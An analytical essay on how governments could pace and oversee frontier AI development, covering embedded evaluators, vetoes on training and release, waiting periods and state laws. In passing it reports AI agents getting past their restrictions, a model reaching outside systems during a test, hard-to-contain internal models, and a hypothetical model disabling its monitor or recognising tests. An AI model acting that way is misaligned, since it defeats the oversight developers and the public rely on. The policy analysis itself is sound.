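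AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Even if the companies' motives are good, a broad antitrust exemption would let a handful of executives set the pace of AI together, and the government would have less control over them than it has now. A limit written into law avoids this problem, because each company would obey it without needing an agreement with its rivals. So the antitrust argument shows that companies need the government either to let them coordinate or to set a rule that makes coordination unnecessary.

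### Verification

Even if two companies lawfully agreed to slow down, each would gain by secretly carrying on, and neither could see inside the other's data centres. Promises to the public have the same weakness. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic welcomed the safety plans that more than 16 companies had committed to follow, but wanted governments to enforce transparency about those plans and help measure the most serious dangers.

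Amodei's answer in September was the embedded evaluator. He called this the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable, and compared it to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. An evaluator a company invites in can report a broken promise but cannot punish it, and the company could end the arrangement.

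The voluntary approach has still achieved something. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example. On September 29 the leading developers signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. But a company can decline to take part, and that company may be the one that most needs watching. By November Amodei had concluded that only a legal mandate could ensure "universal compliance", as VandeHei and Allen quote him. OpenAI's proposal of the same day would also depend on verification, but Constantin points out that it doesn't name anyone to check compliance or any consequence for breaking the rules.

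This is a strong argument for compulsory access, though the inspectors needn't be civil servants. It is a weaker argument for a veto. If companies had already agreed on sensible limits, having an inspector confirm that they were complying might be enough. A veto becomes necessary when a company openly intends to do something that others consider too dangerous.

### Legitimacy and joint governance

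Unlike the other three arguments, the argument from legitimacy would keep most of its force even if the companies were cautious, coordinated and honest. A company might judge perfectly how capable to make its next model and still have no right to make that decision for billions of people who never chose the company.

Altman said in August that he feared a handful of companies or people could control AI, leaving everyone else without a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Amodei wrote in November that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up legitimacy for efficiency or security. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, explains that Amodei was rejecting the idea that people should let AI govern them. The same reasoning also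 counts against letting a company govern them.

It also counts against some kinds of government control. An official who can halt a model for any reason, without published rules or an appeal to a court, is hardly more accountable than a chief executive. An American official also doesn't answer to voters in India or Brazil, whose lives the decision may change just as much. In a September interview, Amodei worried that a government acting alone might misuse AI as readily as a company. The News International's *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI* (2026) reports that he preferred a combination of democratically elected governments. He hesitated to speak of "handing over" control and suggested "some kind of joint governance" instead.

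Amodei fears specific abuses of AI by the state. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he notes that trained soldiers may refuse an unlawful order, whereas a fully automated drone army could obey it. An AI system could also piece together every citizen's private life from data that is already widely available. Governments would find it harder to abuse AI in these ways if each could watch the others.

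How well joint governance worked would depend on the voting rule. If five governments each had a veto, and each independently rejected 10% of safe models by mistake, together they would block 41% of safe models, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If a majority decided, at least three governments would have to make the same mistake to block a safe model, and the figure would fall below 1%. A majority would be equally unlikely to approve a dangerous model if each government wrongly approved 10% of them. In reality, allied governments would read the same test reports and share some of their mistakes, so a majority would be wrong more often than this. A government also might not accept a majority vote against its own leading company.

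### How much power each leader would give the state

| Leader and date in 2026 | What the government would do | Limit or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, until June | Make companies disclose safety procedures, tests and serious incidents | No power to stop a model |
| Amodei, June | Require outside tests, and block or reverse a release | Four named risks only |
| Altman and Hassabis, July | Support one US-led body that sets standards, certifies compliance and restricts access to dangerous models | The two plans and Amodei's differ on how much power Washington should hold |
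| Musk, September | Support the general direction of Amodei's plan | General backing for a slowdown |
| Amodei, September | Require embedded evaluators, help companies agree on limits to the pace, and negotiate with rival states | Some steps may prove unachievable |
| Amodei, November | Block training as well as release, and impose a wait before a model helps build the next | An early outline of a law |
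| Altman and Brockman, November | Unspecified; developers would agree on limits to capability | No enforcer and no first limit |
| Hassabis, November | Join a global pact that humans must always control AI | A principle rather than a power |
| Suleyman, December | Regulate | No particular powers |

Amodei's position changed most. In his January essay, he still worried about regulating too much. Lawfare highlighted that he wanted to spare smaller companies that don't work at the frontier, and that he insisted an honest search for signs of danger must allow for finding none. In June, he explained that disclosure had seemed the right policy while nobody knew what form the risks would take, because rules written too early might impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers.

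Amodei changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, revealed serious risks to computer security. He wanted an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Officials could block a release only over these risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The testers could be civil servants, or private firms that the government authorises and inspects. He said the state might need stronger powers if models ever came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

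Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, published plans of their own that summer. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three leaders favoured independent tests before release and a single standards body under American leadership. None wanted a broad crackdown, and all would apply the rules only to the few most powerful models. They disagreed on how much power the US government should have, and Amodei wanted an agency that could forbid a release.

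The September essay went beyond individual releases to the speed of the whole field. Amodei set out a three-step plan, whose steps need not happen in strict order:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
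3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but saw no need to wait for legislation before starting work. Musk also said development had to slow down. Altman argued for shared international standards at the UN Security Council the same month.

On November 30, Amodei named five principles for a US law. The first three would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and the fifth is to pace the frontier as a whole. The government could forbid a company to train a model, while the June plan covered only deployment. The federal law would mainly set a minimum, and in most areas states could add stricter rules.

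In their statement that day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to demonstrate their safeguards before passing each limit. Their aim is arguably more radical than Amodei's, since they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future, but they give the state no definite task. Hassabis endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on human control. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, said in an interview that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

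These leaders' positions have moved closer together in tone than in content. Amodei has described the state's powers in the most detail, and he is the only one of them who asks for a government veto on training. Yet he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are so large, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He doesn't say what evidence would change the company's view, and his plan leaves that judgement to the company unless the government uses its veto.

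### Analysts with other reasons

Some analysts want governments involved but see the problem differently from the executives. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that AI already moves too fast for public institutions and may soon move too fast for its developers. He would therefore let society choose the speed of development, going faster when its defences are ready and slower when they aren't. He thinks a pause would be a blunder because development might resume under worse conditions.

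Leicht also admits that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, which is the main gap in the idea. This lets opponents attack versions that no one proposed and supporters promise benefits that no actual mechanism would bring. He expects governments to try pacing anyway once the speed of progress alarms them, and worries that they will adopt a poor design if nobody has prepared a better one.

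Karpf supports regulation out of distrust of the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but concludes that a company winning the race shouldn't set its rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Both writers treat the executives' support for regulation as a reason to examine its details more closely.

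Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the US Department of Homeland Security, questions how the industry measures success. He told the Associated Press that the public tolerates significant AI failures but not commercial airline crashes. The comparison helps explain why a competitive industry can have a stable safety regime. But aviation regulators can study many flights of the same aircraft, while AI developers replace their models every few months.

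### Liability, insurance and industry standards

A government can also leave the decisions to companies and make them pay for the harm they cause. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages when a company causes limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them and charge careless ones more.

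Liability has an advantage over licensing because no official has to know in advance which precautions work. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need. Liability also covers both internal use and public release, and it gives officials no new power they could abuse.

Liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most 1% of its assets, or $1 billion. Ordinary liability gives it about a hundredth of the incentive it should have, and no insurer could cover the rest. Weil's extra damages would narrow the gap by charging companies for near misses. But that requires a near miss that harms somebody, a victim willing to sue, and a court that reaches a verdict before the technology has changed. The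 attack on Hugging Face caused little economic damage, so ordinary compensation would be small however alarming the episode was.

Industry standards can change faster than statutes, and the engineers who write them know the technology. Judges can also use them when deciding whether a company was careless. But on their own, standards are voluntary, so a company under pressure from competitors can interpret them loosely or drop them.

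Amodei wants to keep liability but disagrees with those who think it is enough. Mowshowitz quotes this part of the November essay and agrees, because he thinks the incentives don't line up. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that passed every required test could still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

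## Inspection and the power to block a model

Liability makes a company pay only after something has gone wrong, while inspection and the power to block a model should work earlier. A developer about to train a model well beyond its last one would first assess the risks itself. Outsiders would then test the model, embedded evaluators would report on how the company handles it, and a government body would decide whether the company may go ahead. If the body refused, the company could appeal. The outline of a law that Amodei published in November covers most of these steps. No US law includes all of them, but companies, evaluators and state legislatures have tried some.

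### The developer's own risk assessment

Amodei's outline, which Lifland quotes at length, would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model, and another when it starts using the model internally. Both would cover misalignment, monitoring and security. Before training there is no model to examine, so the company must extrapolate from smaller versions and the previous generation. It can be more definite about the setup, such as which computers the agents will run on, who will read the logs and who could copy the weights. These details matter a great deal because OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions during training and testing.

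The company writes the assessment and is also the first to judge it. Amodei conceded in September that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The reasoning can also be weak even if the company hides nothing. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. Among other problems, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR did not show that the risk was high, but an official who received only the company's summary would have had trouble noticing that the conclusion was poorly supported.

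### Tests by outsiders

Government agencies, or organisations they license, would then have to test the model. They would need the model, the software that turns it into an agent, and enough information about its training to know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, explained in October that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anyone who tests only the bare model may therefore underestimate what people will be able to do with it. Repeating another tester's work may also require the weights, which companies guard closely.

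Some dangers are easier to test for than others. Testers can ask untrained volunteers to plan a step in a laboratory procedure, with and without the model's help, and compare the results. There is no such direct test for loss of control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score may show only that training taught the model to do well on that test. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, also considers companies' safety claims too vague to confirm or refute. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. A licensing law needs a pass mark, but nobody can yet defend a particular one for loss of control, so officials would have to rely heavily on judgement.

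Testers may also be too lenient with the companies they evaluate. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Companies could pay them as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rules out a bonus for a pass, but a company could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year. The evaluators would also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). A competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would license evaluators and hold them to standards.

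Having AI developers pay for their own evaluations may be a smaller problem than letting them choose the evaluator and negotiate the fee. National banks pay for their own supervision, but their regulator sets the fee and chooses the examiners. A government could likewise collect a fee from AI developers and assign each of them an evaluator.

### Evaluators inside the company

Tests show how a model behaves at the time of testing. Evaluators who work inside the company can also see how it trains the model, whether staff follow the company's own safety rules, and what managers do when a test goes badly. Amodei cited banking as the precedent for this arrangement.

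American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round. The examiners read internal documents, question managers and tell the bank to correct any faults they find. If the bank doesn't, the regulator can fine it, remove executives or restrict its growth. The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's total assets in 2018, after the bank had opened millions of accounts without customers' consent, and kept the cap for more than seven years. These powers are useful only if supervisors use them in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had identified problems but not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

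Anthropic has given outsiders something like an examiner's access, but not an examiner's powers. On September 18 it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly and would prefer pooled or government funding, but no such fund exists. Accenture has reasons to stay on good terms with a company that is its supplier, its customer and the subject of its inspection, though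 a firm that big hardly depends on one client for its survival.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need, including that they hold no equity in the company they examine. METR's team arrived at Anthropic in October. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, and it decides what information falls into those categories.

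The terms of METR's November assessment are better than those of the earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. In the November assessment, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are missing.

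The UK Parliament has not been able to see the redacted information either. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. A week later White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information was too commercially sensitive to share, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White 2026). Bank regulators deal with the same problem by receiving confidential information under a legal duty to keep it secret. Their examiners mostly can't publish what they find, but they can compel a bank to act. METR has no such power over the companies it reviews, though it can publish most of its conclusions.

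Six people can also notice only so much. Suppose an incident involved about 1,200 agents, as the message board in the OpenAI case did, and each agent's transcript took an hour to read. Six evaluators working 40 hours a week would need five weeks to read them all. They could have AI sort the transcripts, but then they would depend on a system that might share the fault they were looking for. And since their access resembles that of the internal risk teams, they may miss whatever those teams miss.

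Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared office where some of those people also work. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of these employees. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning and suggested that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold, which partly answers the concern about closeness. But Anthropic could still end the arrangement unless a law prevented it.

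### Who decides, and on what proof

Suppose the evaluators report that the new model sometimes disables the software that monitors it, and the company wants to use it anyway. Whether it may do so depends on who must prove what. Four designs for such a rule were in circulation by the end of November 2026.

| Design | Who decides | What someone has to show | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation-style agency (Amodei, June) | A federal agency | Outside tests reveal one of four named risks | Release |
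| Standards body (Altman and Hassabis, July) | One US-led body | The developer meets the body's standards | Mainly release |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | A federal judge in Washington | The government proves a foreseeable, imminent and very large harm | Release and use |
| Amodei's outline (November) | The government, through a defined administrative process | An "unacceptable risk to the public" | Training, internal deployment and release |

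The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a manufacturer to show that a new aircraft design meets published standards before any airline may carry passengers in it, so missing evidence keeps the plane on the ground. Anthropic's June framework, described in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026), did not go as far, because officials would have needed a reason to refuse. Aviation is also a warning about delegation. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

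The single standards body that Constantin found in the plans of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei would write the rules, certify companies that follow them and restrict access to models it considers too dangerous. A similar body in finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency. Such a body can hire specialists and revise its rules faster than Congress can revise a statute. But expulsion hurts a broker only because the law generally requires membership. Without a similar law, an AI developer that lost its certificate might lose some customers but keep operating, and it would lose no customers over a model that only its employees use.

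Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, puts most of the burden on the government. Officials could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's evasion of its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

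According to Hashim, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

The word "imminent" could exclude many of the cases that worry Anthropic. A judge might well refuse an order because the internet takeover Amodei feared within 6 to 12 months was foreseeable but not imminent. The word could also exclude severe but unlikely harms. If evaluators saw a 5% chance that a model would cause 10,000 deaths, the expected toll would be 500. An aviation regulator would ground an aircraft at far lower odds, but a judge who took "imminent" to mean "likely and soon" would let the model go ahead.

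Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved. The government had used export controls against its models in June, and the administration still hasn't published its framework for access to frontier models, as Conner (2026) explains in *The Many Open Questions*. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. He still thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated research. But under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

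Six weeks later Amodei described a much stronger power. The November text requires an "unacceptable risk to the public" rather than a proven imminent catastrophe, and it explicitly covers training and internal deployment. A "well-defined administrative process" would protect the company from arbitrary or secret decisions. American courts normally overturn an agency's factual judgement only if it was arbitrary or lacked adequate evidence. If Congress kept that rule, a company could appeal, but the judge would not decide the facts afresh, as a judge would under the October draft.

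Officials would still face close calls. Brinsa reports that METR, using figures in Anthropic's private risk report, calculated that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. If a legal duty began at a factor of two, the company and the agency could argue about that figure for months. Lifland expects such contested decisions to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He supports the power to block anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic by December 1.

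### Why a veto on release comes too late

On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. These are employees' opinions, and outsiders can't check the tests behind them. But neither company's response, as Axios reported it, resolved the problem. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back.

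An agency with power only over releases could do nothing about models that companies use only internally. Blocking a release might even make matters worse. The company would lose the revenue but keep the model, and the model's most valuable remaining use may be research on the next one. The company would then shift its effort towards that research, which is the activity officials see least of. The block would also keep the model from customers and independent researchers, who might have found faults that employees had missed.

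Outsiders can examine how AI companies use their own models internally, as METR did when it studied the risk of rogue deployments at four companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted it. A government could therefore build on this kind of inspection, but it would have to make it routine and give it legal consequences.

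Timing a veto on internal use is harder. A large training run has a recognisable start, but at that point nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Much more evidence is available later, but internal deployment often doesn't begin on a single day. Governments could let training start under agreed conditions and make the company stop for a decision at fixed stages, for example when a partly trained model reaches a certain score or before it gets access to the company's own code. Officials could then refuse the next stage while the model was still in a closed environment. They would need people on site to tell them when the company had reached each stage.

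### What a second approval achieves

Suppose a company wrongly passes a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly stops a safe one 10% of the time, and an agency makes mistakes at the same rates. If both must approve, a dangerous model gets through only when both miss the danger:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%

A safe model needs two correct approvals, so the chance that at least one of them stops it is:

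1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19, or 19%

The second approval thus prevents four fifths of the wrongful passes and nearly doubles the wrongful stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous models are. If 10 out of 100 models were dangerous, the company alone would on average pass 2 dangerous models and stop 9 safe ones. With the agency, 0.4 dangerous models would pass and about 17 safe ones would be stopped. The agency would therefore stop about five extra safe models for each extra dangerous one. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, it would stop about 56 extra safe models for each extra dangerous one. That could still be worthwhile, because a company whose safe model is stopped can usually gather more evidence and apply again, while a dangerous model may do lasting harm.

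All of this assumes that the agency's mistakes are independent of the company's, but both may rely on the same evidence. When METR reviewed an Anthropic pilot risk report in 2025, all the non-public evidence it received came from the company: internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with employees. If the company's tests don't reveal a dangerous ability, an agency that reads the same results will probably miss it too.

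The table keeps each side's error rates the same and changes only how often they make the same mistake.

| Overlap between the two sides' mistakes | Dangerous models passed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 4% | 19% |
| Partial | 12% | 14.5% |
| Complete | 20% | 10% |

In the middle row, the agency misses 60% of the dangers that the company missed, so both miss 12% of dangers (0.2 × 0.6). The agency also stops 55% of the safe models that the company stopped, so fewer safe models fail only one of the two approvals. With complete overlap, the agency always agrees with the company, so its approval adds only delay.

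A second reader can still help when the evidence is ambiguous. METR and Anthropic disagreed about how much the staff survey in the February risk report showed. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence in its November assessment had several plausible interpretations. But a second reader can't correct the results of a test if the model recognised that it was being tested. In that case, the agency needs different evidence, such as its own unannounced tests or records of how the model behaves in everyday use inside the company. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to collect those records.

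The error rates might also change once the agency exists. If managers relied on it to catch their mistakes and began to pass 40% of dangerous models, the share getting past both checks would double from 4% to 8%, even if their errors were independent of the agency's. Appeals could have the same effect. Suppose managers still pass 20% of dangerous models and the agency stops 80% of those it sees, but a court overturns a quarter of the agency's correct decisions. The agency's effective failure rate would rise from 20% to 40%, and 8% of dangerous models would get through. Appeals are allowed because courts would also release some safe models that the agency had stopped by mistake.

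### State laws and the dispute over preemption

Three states have passed laws that cover the early steps, but none requires official approval before a developer releases a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, incident reports and confidential risk summaries. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

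Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, the first auditors would examine companies that had already automated much of their research.

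Congress could override, or preempt, these laws. Hashim reports that both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's October draft would displace the three states' rules on frontier AI but leave laws on matters such as child safety in place. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a federal law displacing state safety laws should at least be able to evolve.

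Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised a revision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November outline lets states add stricter rules, and he recalled opposing a 2025 attempt to block state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Mowshowitz, who quotes him on this, would allow only the narrowest preemption of frontier safety rules, limited to subjects the federal law covers. He sees more room for national rules on everyday matters such as content labelling.

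Supporters of preemption want to spare companies a patchwork of state duties, but differences in reporting rules are manageable. A company that must notify California within 15 days and New York within 72 hours can prepare one report and meet the shorter deadline. Blocking authority is harder to divide among states. If Illinois forbade a training run, the developer could move it to a data centre in Texas, and the finished model would be just as dangerous to people in Illinois. This is a good reason for a federal power to block, but it doesn't justify removing the states' audits and reporting duties, especially before a federal agency has the staff and legal authority to take them over.

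## Waiting periods and limits on capability

A veto lets officials judge one model at a time, but much of the worry in 2026 is about how quickly new models follow one another. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offered tentative proposals for American rules. By December the debate had settled on four kinds of rule, most of which need measurements that officials can't yet make.

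| Rule | What it limits | What officials must be able to measure | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | The quality of the AI that helps with research | Which model does the research, and when the company finished it | Many small upgrades, or smaller models that the rule exempts |
| Research compute cap | Experiments, training runs and AI labour | All the company's chips, and what each one is doing | Mislabelled, hidden or outsourced work |
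| Permission tied to a safety case | Models whose safety nobody has shown | How likely a model is to cause serious harm | A persuasive argument with weak evidence |
| Ceiling on capability | How able any model may become | Capability, on one scale for all companies | Gains that the scale doesn't register |

### How a waiting period works

In Amodei's version, which Lifland quotes in full, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. In the meantime, the company could still test the new model, and its researchers could keep using the previous one.

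The effect therefore depends on how much worse the previous model is. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and the software would double in quality every 30 days without any rule (r = 1). If the government imposes a 60-day wait, the doubling time settles at 60 days. The researchers then always use software from 60 days ago, which is half as good as the newest, so they work at half speed and each doubling takes twice as long. In general, if D is the doubling time without a rule and W is the wait, the new doubling time D′ satisfies

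D′ = D × 2^(W/D′)

| Doubling time without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 189 days | 218 days | 235 days |
| 90 days | 99 days | 125 days | 140 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days | 72 days |

A 60-day wait makes slow research take about a fifth longer, but makes very fast research take twice as long. Amodei calls the wait a "control rod" for this reason, after the rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. The wait would also rule out the extreme case in which r is 2 and the time between doublings shrinks toward zero, because progress in any 60-day period would depend only on software that existed when the period began. Progress could still accelerate, but less abruptly.

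A company must not be able to restart or backdate a waiting period unnoticed. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training and send an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. The developer may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. Training may continue in the meantime, because pausing it would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and their methods would keep improving during the pause. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already doing damage. To enforce the rule, inspectors would have to compare the filed hashes with the models that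 the company's research agents run on.

The words "significantly greater" leave a loophole. A developer could improve its model by 5% at a time and call each step insignificant, yet after 14 steps the model would be nearly twice as good. The hash scheme closes this loophole by comparing every checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. It also penalises developers that wrongly claim an exemption. Someone still has to decide how much improvement counts as substantial, and companies and officials would probably argue about that as they would about any other threshold.

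### How much delay to expect

The AI Futures Project has simulated Amodei's proposal. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the project's latest model for a later milestone, superintelligence.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
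| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The figures for the first two milestones are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. They also depend on the generous assumption that every small improvement to a model has to wait. If only large improvements had to wait, the delay would presumably be shorter. Gould and Bostock's result agrees fairly well with Lifland's, but it is hardly independent support because both come from the same project's modelling.

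These delays are much shorter than Amodei wants. He argued in his September essay that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. According to Gould and Bostock, the wait slows progress so little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A longer wait would widen that gap. In the simple calculation above, a six-month wait would lengthen a 30-day doubling time to about 102 days, compared with 72 days for a 90-day wait.

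### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. In August 2026, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also tightened network access and permissions across its research systems. This pause and the wider one in September both followed a containment failure, so they were more like responses to an accident than decisions to develop AI more slowly.

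Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time for better security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work and that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". The company's 14-day wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

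The AI Futures Project's model estimates that the six-week delay sets progress back by only 2–3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because only the training run is delayed. Researchers keep running experiments and improving their methods, some of the chips meant for the run can help them, and the run that starts in January will use what they have learned since November. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would make research 5% faster than the current one, going 42 days without it would lose about two days of work. A 14-day wait delays progress more because it applies again to every later model, including those that speed up research much more.

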